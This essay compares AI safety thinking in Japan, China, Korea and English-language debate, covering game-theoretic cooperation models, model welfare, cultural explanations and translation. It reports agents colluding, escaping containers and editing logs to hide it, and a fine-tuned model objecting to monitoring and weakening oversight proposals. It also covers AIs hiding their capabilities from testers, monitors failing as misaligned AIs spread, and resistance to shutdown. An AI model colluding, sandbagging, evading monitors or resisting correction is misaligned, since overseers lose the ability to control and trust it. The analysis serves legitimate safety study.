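A machine that expects to deal with people for a long time has a further reason to behave well. Suppose that in each round it gets R = 3 if both sides cooperate. If it cheats, it gets T = 5 once, and then P = 1 in every later round because people stop cooperating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the machine's patience, meaning how much it values the next round compared with this one. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

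δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a machine that values tomorrow at least half as much as today will cooperate.

If people lose the power to punish, the machine can get 3 in every round without their help, so P rises to 3 and the threshold becomes 2/2, or 1. No machine is that patient, so cooperation fails. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain before P reaches 3, since the threshold is already 0.67 at P = 2.

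Thompson (2025) makes the best economic case that cooperation could last, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. It could seize all the zinc people have, but they would then produce much less. A patient machine would do better to tax them, like a dictator who wants to keep collecting taxes in future years. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AI only short-term goals, which some safety researchers recommend, could make a powerful one more predatory. If several superintelligences competed, people could move to the one that took least. Even a machine with only one chance to take from people might pay them in advance, because it can't seize goods they haven't produced yet.

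All of this depends on human output being worth something to the machine. Thompson relies on comparative advantage for this, but that can fail. In the energy example, if the machine could replace the miners at no loss, its income would not fall after the theft (the case where P = 3). Even if Thompson is right, the outcome may be far from symbiosis. People get nothing in return for the tax, and he accepts that the same logic fits a rational slave-owner. Mohseni explains that a peaceful bargain can be this bad because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, since a strong machine could outbid them for land and energy.

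Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to create repeated dealings of this kind. At present a company can shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals it dislikes. A capable AI therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do people who see this coming. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and the prospect of more bargains would make peace worth more than war. Courts could not enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to bring the case. This is the English-language proposal closest to Yamakawa's mutual benefit treaty, and it is clearer about what the AI gets. The peace would last only as long as people had something to sell, however. Mohseni points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most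 capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans, and those are the ones Yamakawa is preparing for.

### What care would have to add

Caring about people could keep the machine cooperating when punishment no longer does. Suppose the machine can manage without people, so P = 3, but it values their welfare enough to get an extra 1 from every round of cooperation. R rises to 4 and the threshold falls back to 0.5. If it gets an extra 2 instead, it gains nothing by cheating, even for one round. In the energy example, the machine would have to value the human's life at 5 units of B, minus whatever it gained from trading with the human.

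How much care is enough depends on what else the machine could do with the resources. For a machine that no longer needs people, Mohseni derives a minimum,

α ≥ κx/(κx + b),

where α is the weight the machine gives to human welfare (from 0 to 1), κ is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources, x is the share of resources people need, and b is their welfare before AI, which the model sets at about 0.63. If people need a tenth of the resources, the weight must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare. The trend towards perfect alignment doesn't, as long as more capability keeps making extra resources more valuable to the machine. If the machine's goal is one that it can satisfy, moderate care is enough.

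A defender of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* answered the main objection by describing the manifesto as a plan for what to do if control fails, or if a superintelligence is only partly aligned. He conceded that people would have little of value to offer an all-powerful machine. Mohseni's result suggests that such a plan could help if a partly aligned superintelligence had modest needs. People might then be able to live beside it tolerably, and preparation might affect how well they lived. Partial alignment would not be enough if the machine's needs had no limit.

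The objection that symbiosis cannot replace alignment is therefore correct, at least once machines can do without people. Yamakawa mostly accepts this, since he says his research programme incorporates value alignment and covers cases where alignment alone falls short. The manifesto promises more than this when it describes equal coexistence.

Zeng's plan to give AI empathy at least addresses what is missing. The problem is the other half of co-alignment, in which people also change. If the two sides only need compatible values, a superintelligence could achieve that by changing the people. It might find it easier to make them content with little than to give them much, and a test of whether the two sides agreed would give the same result either way. Zeng and colleagues want humans to make the final decision, but people whose values the machine has shaped are a poor check on it. One safeguard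 would be to preserve people's ability to correct the machine, whatever they currently want from it. In Mohseni's model, people who value that ability need a machine that cares enough to accept correction, even if the machine's own needs are modest.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, proposes a milder kind of two-way alignment, in which the field also helps individuals and society adjust their thinking and behavior to AI. Training doctors to notice when a diagnostic program is likely to be wrong would be an example. People still decide what the AI should achieve, so Shen's version avoids Zeng's problem, but it gives no guidance for when they can't.

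### Whether people can build these reasons in advance

Zeng and colleagues have a good argument for starting early. Bostrom compared people under a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. They answer that people can shape the machines they build, whereas gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour.

Making the result last is harder. A machine might accept fair terms while it depends on people, then have no reason to keep them once it no longer does. If people foresee this, they may halt development even where both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni concludes that commitments are most likely to work if people build them while they can still halt development, although the commitments must then bind a machine that may later outwit their enforcers. This is a problem for Yamakawa's whole plan, because the treaty needs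 people to have leverage and they would lose it during the gradual handover.

Yamakawa answers that AIs would enforce the rules on each other. Mohseni's model suggests when this could work. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 20% of their resources to people, bad ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. Monitors catch half of the bad ones and take 60% of their resources. The average penalty of 30% is more than the 20% they gain by leaving nothing, so the bad ones die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as bad AIs spread among them. Once more than a third of the AIs are bad, the average penalty drops below 20% and the bad ones take over. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch, while the immune system relies on AIs watching each other.

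AI agents have already worked together against the people testing them. *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, that were told to score as high as possible on a benchmark. They built a message board inside a software repository and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages. They then broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. The incident shows that separate agents with the same task can collude on a large scale, which the immune system would have to prevent or detect. It did not test the immune system itself, whose designers want many AIs with diverse values.

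Participants in the first symbiosis dialogue also suggested stronger cyber defences and less concentration of power, so that an AI would gain less by attacking. In the repeated game, this lowers T. If T falls from 5 to 4 while people can still punish, the patience needed drops from 0.5 to 0.33. People would benefit from these measures whether or not symbiosis worked, so they are probably the safest item on the agenda.

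### The dispute over model welfare

Some ways of winning a machine's cooperation might weaken people's control over it while they still have that control. Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, disagreed about this in 2026. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) treats whether people should be concerned about AI models' experiences as an open question. In January 2026 the company published a constitution that it uses to train its model Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is live enough to justify caution.

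Suleyman thinks consciousness very likely requires a living body. He also argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its own moral status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained it to make them. In a separate argument about safety, he predicts that a model that has learned it may deserve rights will act as though it has them, and says that controlling it "may well be impossible".

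The safety argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, since a machine can resist being switched off without feeling anything. Suleyman uses the incident with the 1,200 agents to support this argument, and asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had also believed they had rights. That may be true, but the incident isn't evidence for it, because by his own account the agents were after a high score.

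*Consciousness Cluster* provides some direct evidence. The researchers used 600 short examples to train GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that denied being conscious, to say that it was conscious. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the training had not covered. The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and said it wanted more independence. When asked to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI models, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. Two other models shifted in the same directions, but less. Two versions of Claude had several of these preferences without the extra training.

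These results support part of Suleyman's argument, because claims about consciousness came with a dislike of oversight. But the model acted on its new preferences only when the researchers invited it to. It kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with them, and it expressed more empathy towards people, which is what Zeng hopes for. Most of the tests measured what models said, which may differ from what they would do.

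The new preferences closely match the rights that Zeng expects a superintelligence to ask for, such as privacy and continued existence. Zeng concludes that people should prepare to respect these rights within limits, while Suleyman wants developers not to train models to demand them. Even without that training, instrumental convergence would give a machine reason to resist shutdown, whatever it believed about its own feelings.

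Salib and Goldstein give a different reason to doubt that welfare protections would make people safer. They argue that a right not to be shut down harms people about as much as it benefits the AI, and that people cannot credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI becomes more capable. They prefer contracts because trade leaves both sides better off. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more favourable to welfare protections, since it lists AIs having no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare as an obstacle to stable cooperation. But a promise of welfare could remove this obstacle only if AIs believed it, so the problem of credibility remains.

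eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* pointed out that Microsoft competes with Anthropic, though that doesn't make Suleyman's argument wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that in December 2026 he was still saying Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his position.

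### What evidence would decide between the sides

Suleyman's prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one to treat its own welfare as important, and give both a chance to avoid shutdown when nobody seemed to be watching. If the welfare-trained copy resisted more often, he would be right about today's models; if not, Anthropic's approach would look safer than he fears.

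The argument from trade depends on how much AI still relies on people for labour, chips and electricity. Mohseni recommends tracking this reliance as well as capability. If it fell steadily, people would be losing bargaining power, even if AI companies still employed many of them.

It also matters whether capable AIs stop when they have enough. Yudkowsky cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software. The software had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and made it output the answer. One incident with an old model doesn't settle the question, and customers want this kind of persistence. It would be more worrying if newer models kept gathering resources after finishing a limited task. If newer models reliably stopped, Yamakawa's hope of living beside an imperfectly aligned AI would look more realistic.

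Zeng's plan still needs evidence that an AI that learns empathy early will keep it after becoming much more capable. The organisers of the immune system's collusion contest could estimate how many misaligned agents the design can tolerate by gradually adding more, including among the monitors, until the monitoring fails.

All these tests get less reliable as models improve. If people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, such an AI does best to hide its ability, as long as hiding has few drawbacks and testers rarely detect it. Mohseni shows that this also applies to well-aligned AIs if they value being allowed to continue. Testers could then no longer conclude that a model with weak results was weak, or that a model hiding its ability had bad intentions.

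## Whether culture explains the differences

Culture is a popular explanation for the differences between Asian and English-language thinking about AI. On this view, people in East Asia never drew a sharp line between humans and everything else, so they find it easy to imagine living with intelligent machines, while Westerners think first of controlling them. The idea of symbiosis would then extend an old tradition to AI.

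The cultural explanation holds only if people in Japan, China and Korea feel differently about AI from Americans and Europeans, if that difference comes from older traditions, and if it affects what researchers write and what governments do. There is decent evidence of some differences in feeling, but much less for the other two conditions.

### The case for culture

Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, clearly stated the cultural explanation in *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018). He wrote that Shinto doesn't treat humans as special, because spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and empty spaces. He remembered a Japanese professor showing a picture of a factory robot with a cap and a name. The workers treated the robot as a colleague, and the professor contrasted them with the Luddites, who smashed the looms that were taking their jobs.

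Ito also wondered whether the Western fear of robots comes partly from a history of slavery, since societies that enslaved people on an industrial scale have long feared that the oppressed would rise up. He admitted to being biased "as a Shinto". He also called Shinto Japan's official religion, which it has not been since 1945.

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, set out a more careful version of the cultural explanation before testing it. On this account, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each damaged the Western belief that humans are unique, and a thinking machine would damage it again. Buddhist and neo-Confucian thinkers never held that belief in the same form. The neo-Confucianism of Zhu Xi (1130–1200), which was popular among the samurai, had no creator God and no division between mind and matter. A machine that resembles a person should therefore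 be less upsetting in Japan. In 1928 the Japanese robot builder Makoto Nishimura called artificial humans "nature's grandchildren".

Fiction also suggests that Japanese culture is more welcoming to robots. The robot boy Astro Boy has been fighting crime in Japanese comics since 1951, while American films produced the Terminator. But MacDorman and his colleagues found ambivalence in the Japanese stories too. For example, Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a son and then rejects him.

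For China, the argument usually starts from Confucian ethics, in which a person's duties depend on relationships. Psychologists have a related, testable idea. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two views of the self. People with an "independent" view see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an "interdependent" view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. If AI is part of the surroundings, the first group should want to control it and the second should want a connection with it.

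### Surveys about robots

Early surveys gave little support to the idea that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, asked 467 people from seven countries how far they agreed with 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". On interacting with robots, scored from 1 (most relaxed) to 5 (most negative), Americans averaged 1.49, Japanese 1.75 and Chinese 2.17. The difference between Americans and Japanese was not statistically significant, but the Chinese were significantly more negative than both, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West.

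The Japanese participants were also the most uneasy of the seven groups about robots with emotions, though only slightly more than the Americans. About half of all participants came from online groups for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the averages are weak evidence about the general public in any country.

MacDorman and his colleagues compared 479 university staff in Indiana with 237 in Osaka. They asked direct questions about robots and also used an implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures with two keys. Someone who links robots with unpleasant things will be quicker when both share a key. The test can pick up associations that people would not admit to, though these are not necessarily their real beliefs.

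When asked directly, both groups preferred people to robots. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), American men averaged −2.23 and Japanese men −1.76. On the implicit test, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots but still preferred people. University staff may not be typical of either country, and 95% of the Japanese group were men.

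Later studies mostly had similar results. The philosopher Makoto Kureha reviewed them in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots", 2021). In one, Korean and American students had strong images of robots, both good and bad, while Japanese students had neither. In another, Japanese and European students were equally positive. Robots that look human are a partial exception. Japanese respondents liked them better than Europeans did in two studies, but in a third, Americans felt more at ease with them than the Japanese did.

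Kureha also found some support for the cultural explanation, as more Japanese than British, Irish or American students say that lifeless things can have souls. But he pointed out that believing this is not the same as being friendly to them. In Japanese folklore, old tools acquire spirits and may curse their owners. A person who hits a television for showing a bad picture is treating it as alive, though not kindly. This matters for AI safety because believing that a machine has a mind of its own could be a reason to befriend it or to stay ready to switch it off.

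### Playing fair with a machine

People in different countries may differ more in how they behave than in how they answer questions. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small amounts of money, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Some played against a person and others against what they were told was an AI.

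In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, with 30 points for each player, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can share, which gives both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

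| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Second players in the Trust game knew when they chose that their partner had trusted them. When that partner was an AI, most Americans took advantage of it and most Japanese did not. People who had exploited an AI in either game then rated their guilt from 0 to 6. The Japanese averaged 2.5 and the Americans 0.7. Karpus and colleagues had expected people in Japan to exploit machines too, though perhaps less often, so the results did not simply confirm what they already believed.

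This is the best evidence that the two countries differ, but it doesn't show why. The researchers used "culture" to mean country of residence. The difference in the Trust game remained after they controlled for religiosity, age, gender and knowledge of game theory. This is weak evidence against religious faith as the explanation, although people can pick up habits from Shinto without being religious. The difference between the countries was less certain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it was not statistically reliable among players who expected their partner to cooperate.

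People who feel guilty about cheating an AI may be more willing to accept the duties towards machines that Zeng describes. But the players in Japan gave up at most 30 points by being fair, and nobody asked them to give up the power to switch the AI off.

### Control or connection

Ge and colleagues addressed control more directly. They surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese about an imagined future AI with a useful job, such as managing a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI.

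| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Want AI to set the terms on which it deals with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

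The groups differed greatly in what they wanted AI to be like. Chinese respondents were more than three times as likely as European Americans to want an AI with feelings. The groups differed much less over control, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale. The Chinese respondents wanted connection as well as control, which sounds more like Zeng's position than Yamakawa's.

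Ge and colleagues did not directly test whether culture explains the differences they found. They first ran a separate survey in which people chose a picture of the ideal relation between a person and their surroundings. The Chinese respondents preferred more influence from the surroundings, as the theory predicts. But the main survey used different people and did not ask them this question, so nobody knows whether those with the more interdependent view were the ones who wanted connection. The Chinese sample was also younger, 70% male and relatively well off for its country. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but something they did not measure could still be responsible.

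All these studies also concern AI with modest abilities. Ge's respondents imagined a helpful product, and Karpus's Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Someone who wants a home assistant with feelings might still be horrified by a superintelligence that has feelings.

### How old is the tradition?

The idea that Shinto explains Japanese robots is called "techno-animism", and it is fairly recent. Kureha traced it to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao at an international conference on industrial design in Kyoto. Umesao said that the gods who once lived in plants and animals had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. His evidence was that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and put rice cakes in front of their televisions. The writer Takuji Okuno coined the term in 1983 and later promoted the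 attitude as one suited to the information age.

The anthropologist Fabio Gygi thinks the theory reveals more about its supporters than about the Japanese. In *Robot Companions*, he called it "a belief about what others believe". One of his examples is a Buddhist robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, which some scholars had presented as a sign of Shinto attitudes. Its makers told a journalist that it never made a mistake and that the service was free. Factories did hold consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s, but stopped when robots became common.

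Gygi also doubts that the ancient Shinto Ito describes existed. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s did much to shape the picture of it as a gentle religion of nature. Buddhist priests also perform a ceremony to make the Buddha present in a statue, which they would hardly need if everybody already thought that objects were alive.

Kureha made a similar argument about harmony with nature. Japanese people cut down so much forest that the country twice faced a crisis before it industrialised. In the second, the government and villages restricted logging and planted trees for practical reasons, and so saved what was left. In a modern survey, Koreans tended to think of nature as a partner, Chinese as a resource, and Japanese, like Americans, as scenery.

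Japanese roboticists often bring up Shinto themselves. MacDorman and colleagues reported that roboticists commonly gave animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots in interviews, but "nobody admitted to believing in animism personally". In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) studied three branches of Japanese robotics, including work on a robot seal and a humanoid, and described how scientists invoke culture to give their work a foundation and help the public accept it. Gray's thesis (2026) reports similar appeals to Shinto and Buddhism from people at robotics sites. The appeal to tradition in the announcement of the symbiosis manifesto fits this pattern.

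The feelings can still be sincere. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes a Buddhist priest holding a memorial service for 109 robot pets in 2018, and it reports amusement there as well as a sense of life. People can mourn a robot dog, and smile at themselves for doing so, without any theory about spirits. Recent culture can also influence people who grew up with it. Matsubara traced his support for the manifesto to Astro Boy, a comic he read as a boy.

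### Robots as government policy

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, looks to the state and publicity for an explanation. In her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), she criticised press releases and promotional videos that show robots as agile as those in science fiction, according to the University of Michigan's *Jennifer Robertson Publishes New Book on Robots, Gender, Family*. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, she warned both anthropologists and roboticists against adding to the hype.

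The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) described Innovation 25, a Japanese government programme that promoted a "robotic lifestyle" and earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Officials hoped that the industry would help end the recession and preserve the extended family. In the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson calls this "retro-tech", new technology used to save an old social order. *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, Kovacic's review of Robertson's book, summarises her view that these policies seem innovative but are not socially innovative at all.

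Robertson now criticizes the cultural explanation, but Gygi showed that three of her earlier articles credited Shinto for the Japanese view of robots, in almost the same words. Culture and government promotion can both be part of the explanation, since a government that wants to sell robots will choose images that people already like.

The policy explanation is more detailed, though. MacDorman and colleagues noted that large Japanese firms retrained workers whom robots replaced, while American firms more often dismissed them. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States. Some planners preferred robots to foreign care workers. Japan had also trained many robotics engineers, who then looked for new uses for their skills.

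If Japanese workers accepted robots because their jobs were safe, they should become more hostile to robots as lifetime employment disappears, as Kureha pointed out. The other explanation, that they accepted robots because they sense life in objects, predicts no such change.

### What else could explain the safety debate

Explaining why Japan likes robots does not explain why its AI safety debate differs. Japan's ageing population helps explain why its government wants AI used widely, but China and Korea are ageing too. Ageing also gives no state a reason to want symbiosis between humans and AI, and Yamakawa's argument does not depend on the age of the population.

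Industrial strategy explains official positions better than culture does. All three governments want their companies to catch up with the leading developers or stay close to them, and none wants safety rules that would slow those companies down. Korean experts' dislike of measures that slow developers fits this explanation, although their jobs may explain it just as well as their nationality does.

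The timing also suggests that strategy explains the differences better than culture does. Official concern in China and Japan grew within months as models became more capable, while Confucian and Shinto traditions did not change in that time.

State funding could also affect the researchers' language. Harmony is an official value in China, where Zeng works for a state academy. Japan's Moonshot research programme has formal plans for robots to live and learn alongside people by 2050, as Gray noted. A scientist who wants public money therefore has a reason to talk about harmony or coexistence. This pressure is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that Zeng or Yamakawa chose his words because of it.

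A shortage of independent funding helps explain why there is so little Japanese research on controlling AI. It also means that a few energetic writers can look like a national school of thought to readers abroad.

Language is the last possible explanation. In *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?*, a forum discussion that Shoka Kadoi started, one participant recommended introductory texts but had to add that they were in English. A lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years thought translation mattered less than the style of argument. He said a small chance of a very specific disaster would not persuade people in Japan, but a high chance of social disruption might. Another participant agreed that grounded arguments should do well in a country known for avoiding risk, and complained that nobody they had met at a recent event had run a dangerous system such as a nuclear plant.

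The language barrier could explain why existential risk remains almost unknown among Japanese politicians. But Yamakawa built on the work of Bostrom and Omohundro, and some Chinese scientists joined the international discussion despite their own language barrier, which this explanation doesn't account for.

### People who share a culture and disagree

Culture does not seem to decide these questions, because people from the same culture disagree about them. Zeng and Xi share a culture and both talk about harmony, but Xi calls AI a tool that must always stay under human control, while Zeng expects to negotiate values with a superintelligence. In Japan, Yamakawa plans for a handover of power, while the Cabinet Office wants guardrails. Yutaka Matsuo, the government adviser, has worked with both.

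Korea is harder to explain by culture. Its safety institute has only a few words about coexistence, although Confucian ethics has been at least as important there as in China. If culture explained the differences, Korea should have its own developed theory of symbiosis.

Americans also differ among themselves. African Americans in Ge's survey wanted connection with AI more than European Americans did, and nearly twice as many wanted an AI with feelings. In the English-language debate, Salib and Goldstein favour legal rights for AIs, while Suleyman opposes even welfare protections.

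Yamakawa has also changed his own mind about whether people can stay in control, and he was Japanese both times.

### Why public attitudes may not explain a few dozen researchers

Two publics can differ on average and still overlap a lot. In Ge's survey, European Americans rated control about half a point higher than Chinese respondents did, but answers within each group typically varied by nearly a full point. If the answers followed a bell curve, the Chinese person would care more about control in about one in three randomly chosen pairs of one person from each group. For connection, where the groups differ most clearly on the five-point scale, the European American would still care more in about one pair in five.

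Researchers are not a random sample of the population either. The symbiosis manifesto has very few signatories compared with Japan's population of more than 120 million, and they signed because they already liked the idea. Japan and Britain would both have enough people willing to sign such a manifesto, whatever the average person thought. A national average doesn't show who finds a job in the field, whom they learn from or what they read.

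Zeng and Yamakawa both have a background in brain-inspired AI, which may matter more than their region. Someone who has spent years trying to build a machine that resembles a mind will probably find it natural to ask what people owe it. This is only a guess based on two people, but it would explain why their views are closer to each other's than to those of their own governments.

Culture probably affects which ideas feel natural to say in public and which images win support, and Yamakawa acknowledges that it influenced his own proposal. To find out how much it matters, researchers could survey AI scientists in Japan, China, Korea, the United States and Britain who do the same kind of work for the same kind of employer. The survey would ask whether objects have souls, how people should ideally relate to their surroundings, and whether humans should always be able to switch off a superintelligence.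 If the answers to the first two questions predicted the answer to the third, that would be evidence for the cultural explanation, which it now lacks.

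## Which terms and ideas fail to translate

A survey comparing views in these countries would have to be in four languages. A Chinese respondent asked about "AI safety" might think of hackers or forbidden political content, and an American asked about "symbiosis" might think of surrender. Some of the apparent disagreements between the countries could therefore be about words. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested testing for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

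### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the words for food safety, seat belt, cybersecurity and national security. When 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024, the English version translated the term as "safety and security".

Having one word for both safety and security is common and does little harm by itself. German engineers use *Sicherheit* for both. Chinese specialists can also distinguish the two when necessary. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese documents use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. Japanese and Korean use the same two characters as *anquan* for safety (*anzen*, *anjeon*) and have other words for security.

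The harder problem is that Chinese regulators also put political content under *anquan*. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the language of Chinese media and politics, examined standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025 and put into effect that November. They list 31 "main *anquan* risks". The list goes back to a technical document of February 2024, which sorted 31 risks into five groups:

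- content that violates "core socialist values", the party's official list of virtues, for example by undermining national unity or promoting terrorism;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking business secrets;
- harm to individuals, including their privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

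Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and kind of content their service offers, and update it at least monthly. The first group can be broad. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity" and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

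Suppose one model accurately explains how Taiwan became a democracy, while another refuses to discuss the subject and generally behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. The content standards and the English-language debate would judge the two models in nearly opposite ways.

| What the model does | Chinese content standards | English-language safety debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
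| Explains how Taiwan became a democracy | Failure | No safety problem |
| Encourages terrorism | Failure | Failure |
| Deceives its testers about how it will behave | Passes if its answers are acceptable | Serious failure |

A bank of questions can't catch the deceptive model, because a model that wants to pass will give the approved answers.

Colville thinks some of what China calls safe is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". He points out that lists of catastrophic AI risks sometimes include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate what people know. He also asked three Chinese chatbots for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with official initiatives. Ten of the companies behind the December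 pledge had also contributed to the standards, so Colville concluded that "safety" in the pledge probably meant political security first.

He was arguing against people who think Chinese and Western views are converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had written that Chinese policy documents were starting to use *anquan* for international concerns, including existential risk. His colleague Scott Singer thought the pledge was strongly similar to foreign companies' commitments, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

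Sheehan and Singer are more convincing on the technical risks. A company can censor its chatbot and also worry that the chatbot will deceive its engineers. The 2026 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that resist shutdown, a risk unrelated to political censorship. But the framework isn't binding, whereas companies must file a chatbot with the regulator and meet its standards before launching it in China. So although Chinese officials recognise deceptive models as dangerous, the law gives developers more reason to worry about models that answer political questions honestly. This disagreement about political speech would remain even if both sides stopped using the word *anquan*.

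The two kinds of safety could also conflict. Colville reports that Zhipu's model, asked about democratisation in Taiwan, replied that there was no such thing. Training a model to answer like this teaches it to say something false whenever a certain subject comes up. Most English-language researchers count honesty as part of alignment, and the effects of narrow training can spread to other behaviour. For example, after GPT-4.1 was trained to call itself conscious, it began to express dislike of monitoring. Colville's tests don't show that censorship makes a model less honest on other subjects, but this would be worth checking.

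### Alignment

Even in English, "alignment" is obscure to people outside the field, who may think of car wheels or of countries that side with a great power. The Japanese, Chinese and Korean translations each lose some of these associations and add others.

The Chinese word for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), which literally suggests bringing things level with each other. It is also the word processor command for lining up text. Staff at Chinese technology companies use it in meetings to mean checking that everybody has the same understanding, which may require either side to change. A Chinese office worker might therefore find Zeng's co-alignment less strange than an English-speaking engineer would, although Chinese researchers also use *duiqi* for ordinary alignment, in which only the model changes.

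Japanese researchers mostly write "alignment" as *arainmento* (アライメント), which copies the English sound. Drivers may know the word from wheel alignment, but to anyone else it conveys little except that the idea is foreign and technical. This probably made things harder for the people who struggled with unfamiliar concepts at the 2023 Tokyo conference. But a word without associations doesn't mislead, and a lecturer can define it from scratch.

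The Korean word for alignment is *jeongnyeol* (정렬), which also describes soldiers forming a line or a spreadsheet sorting a column by date. Somebody who saw "AI *jeongnyeol*" in a headline might expect software that puts files in order. If the word suggests anything about the relationship between people and machines, it is that machines should do what people tell them, which happens to fit the Korean safety institute's view of alignment.

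None of this has much effect on the arguments. One can ask, without using the word, who should change when people and a superintelligence want different things. Russell would have the machine change, while Zeng and Yamakawa would have both sides change. They disagree about the same question, so a better translation wouldn't reconcile them.

Another misunderstanding arises when people leave out what a system is aligned with. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a model can be aligned with the norms of a particular community. A Chinese developer whose model gives the approved answer about Taiwan can therefore truthfully call the model "aligned", meaning aligned with the regulator's values. An American reader might take this to mean that the developer has made progress on keeping a superintelligence from harming people.

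### Controllable and human-centred

Hardly any government objects to "human control", partly because the phrase leaves unclear what is controlled and by whom. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries should ensure "the development of AI is always under human control", in the English version quoted by *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Read literally, this refers to control over development. A government could have that and still be unable to stop a particular system. It could also be able to switch off every system but have no say in what companies build next.

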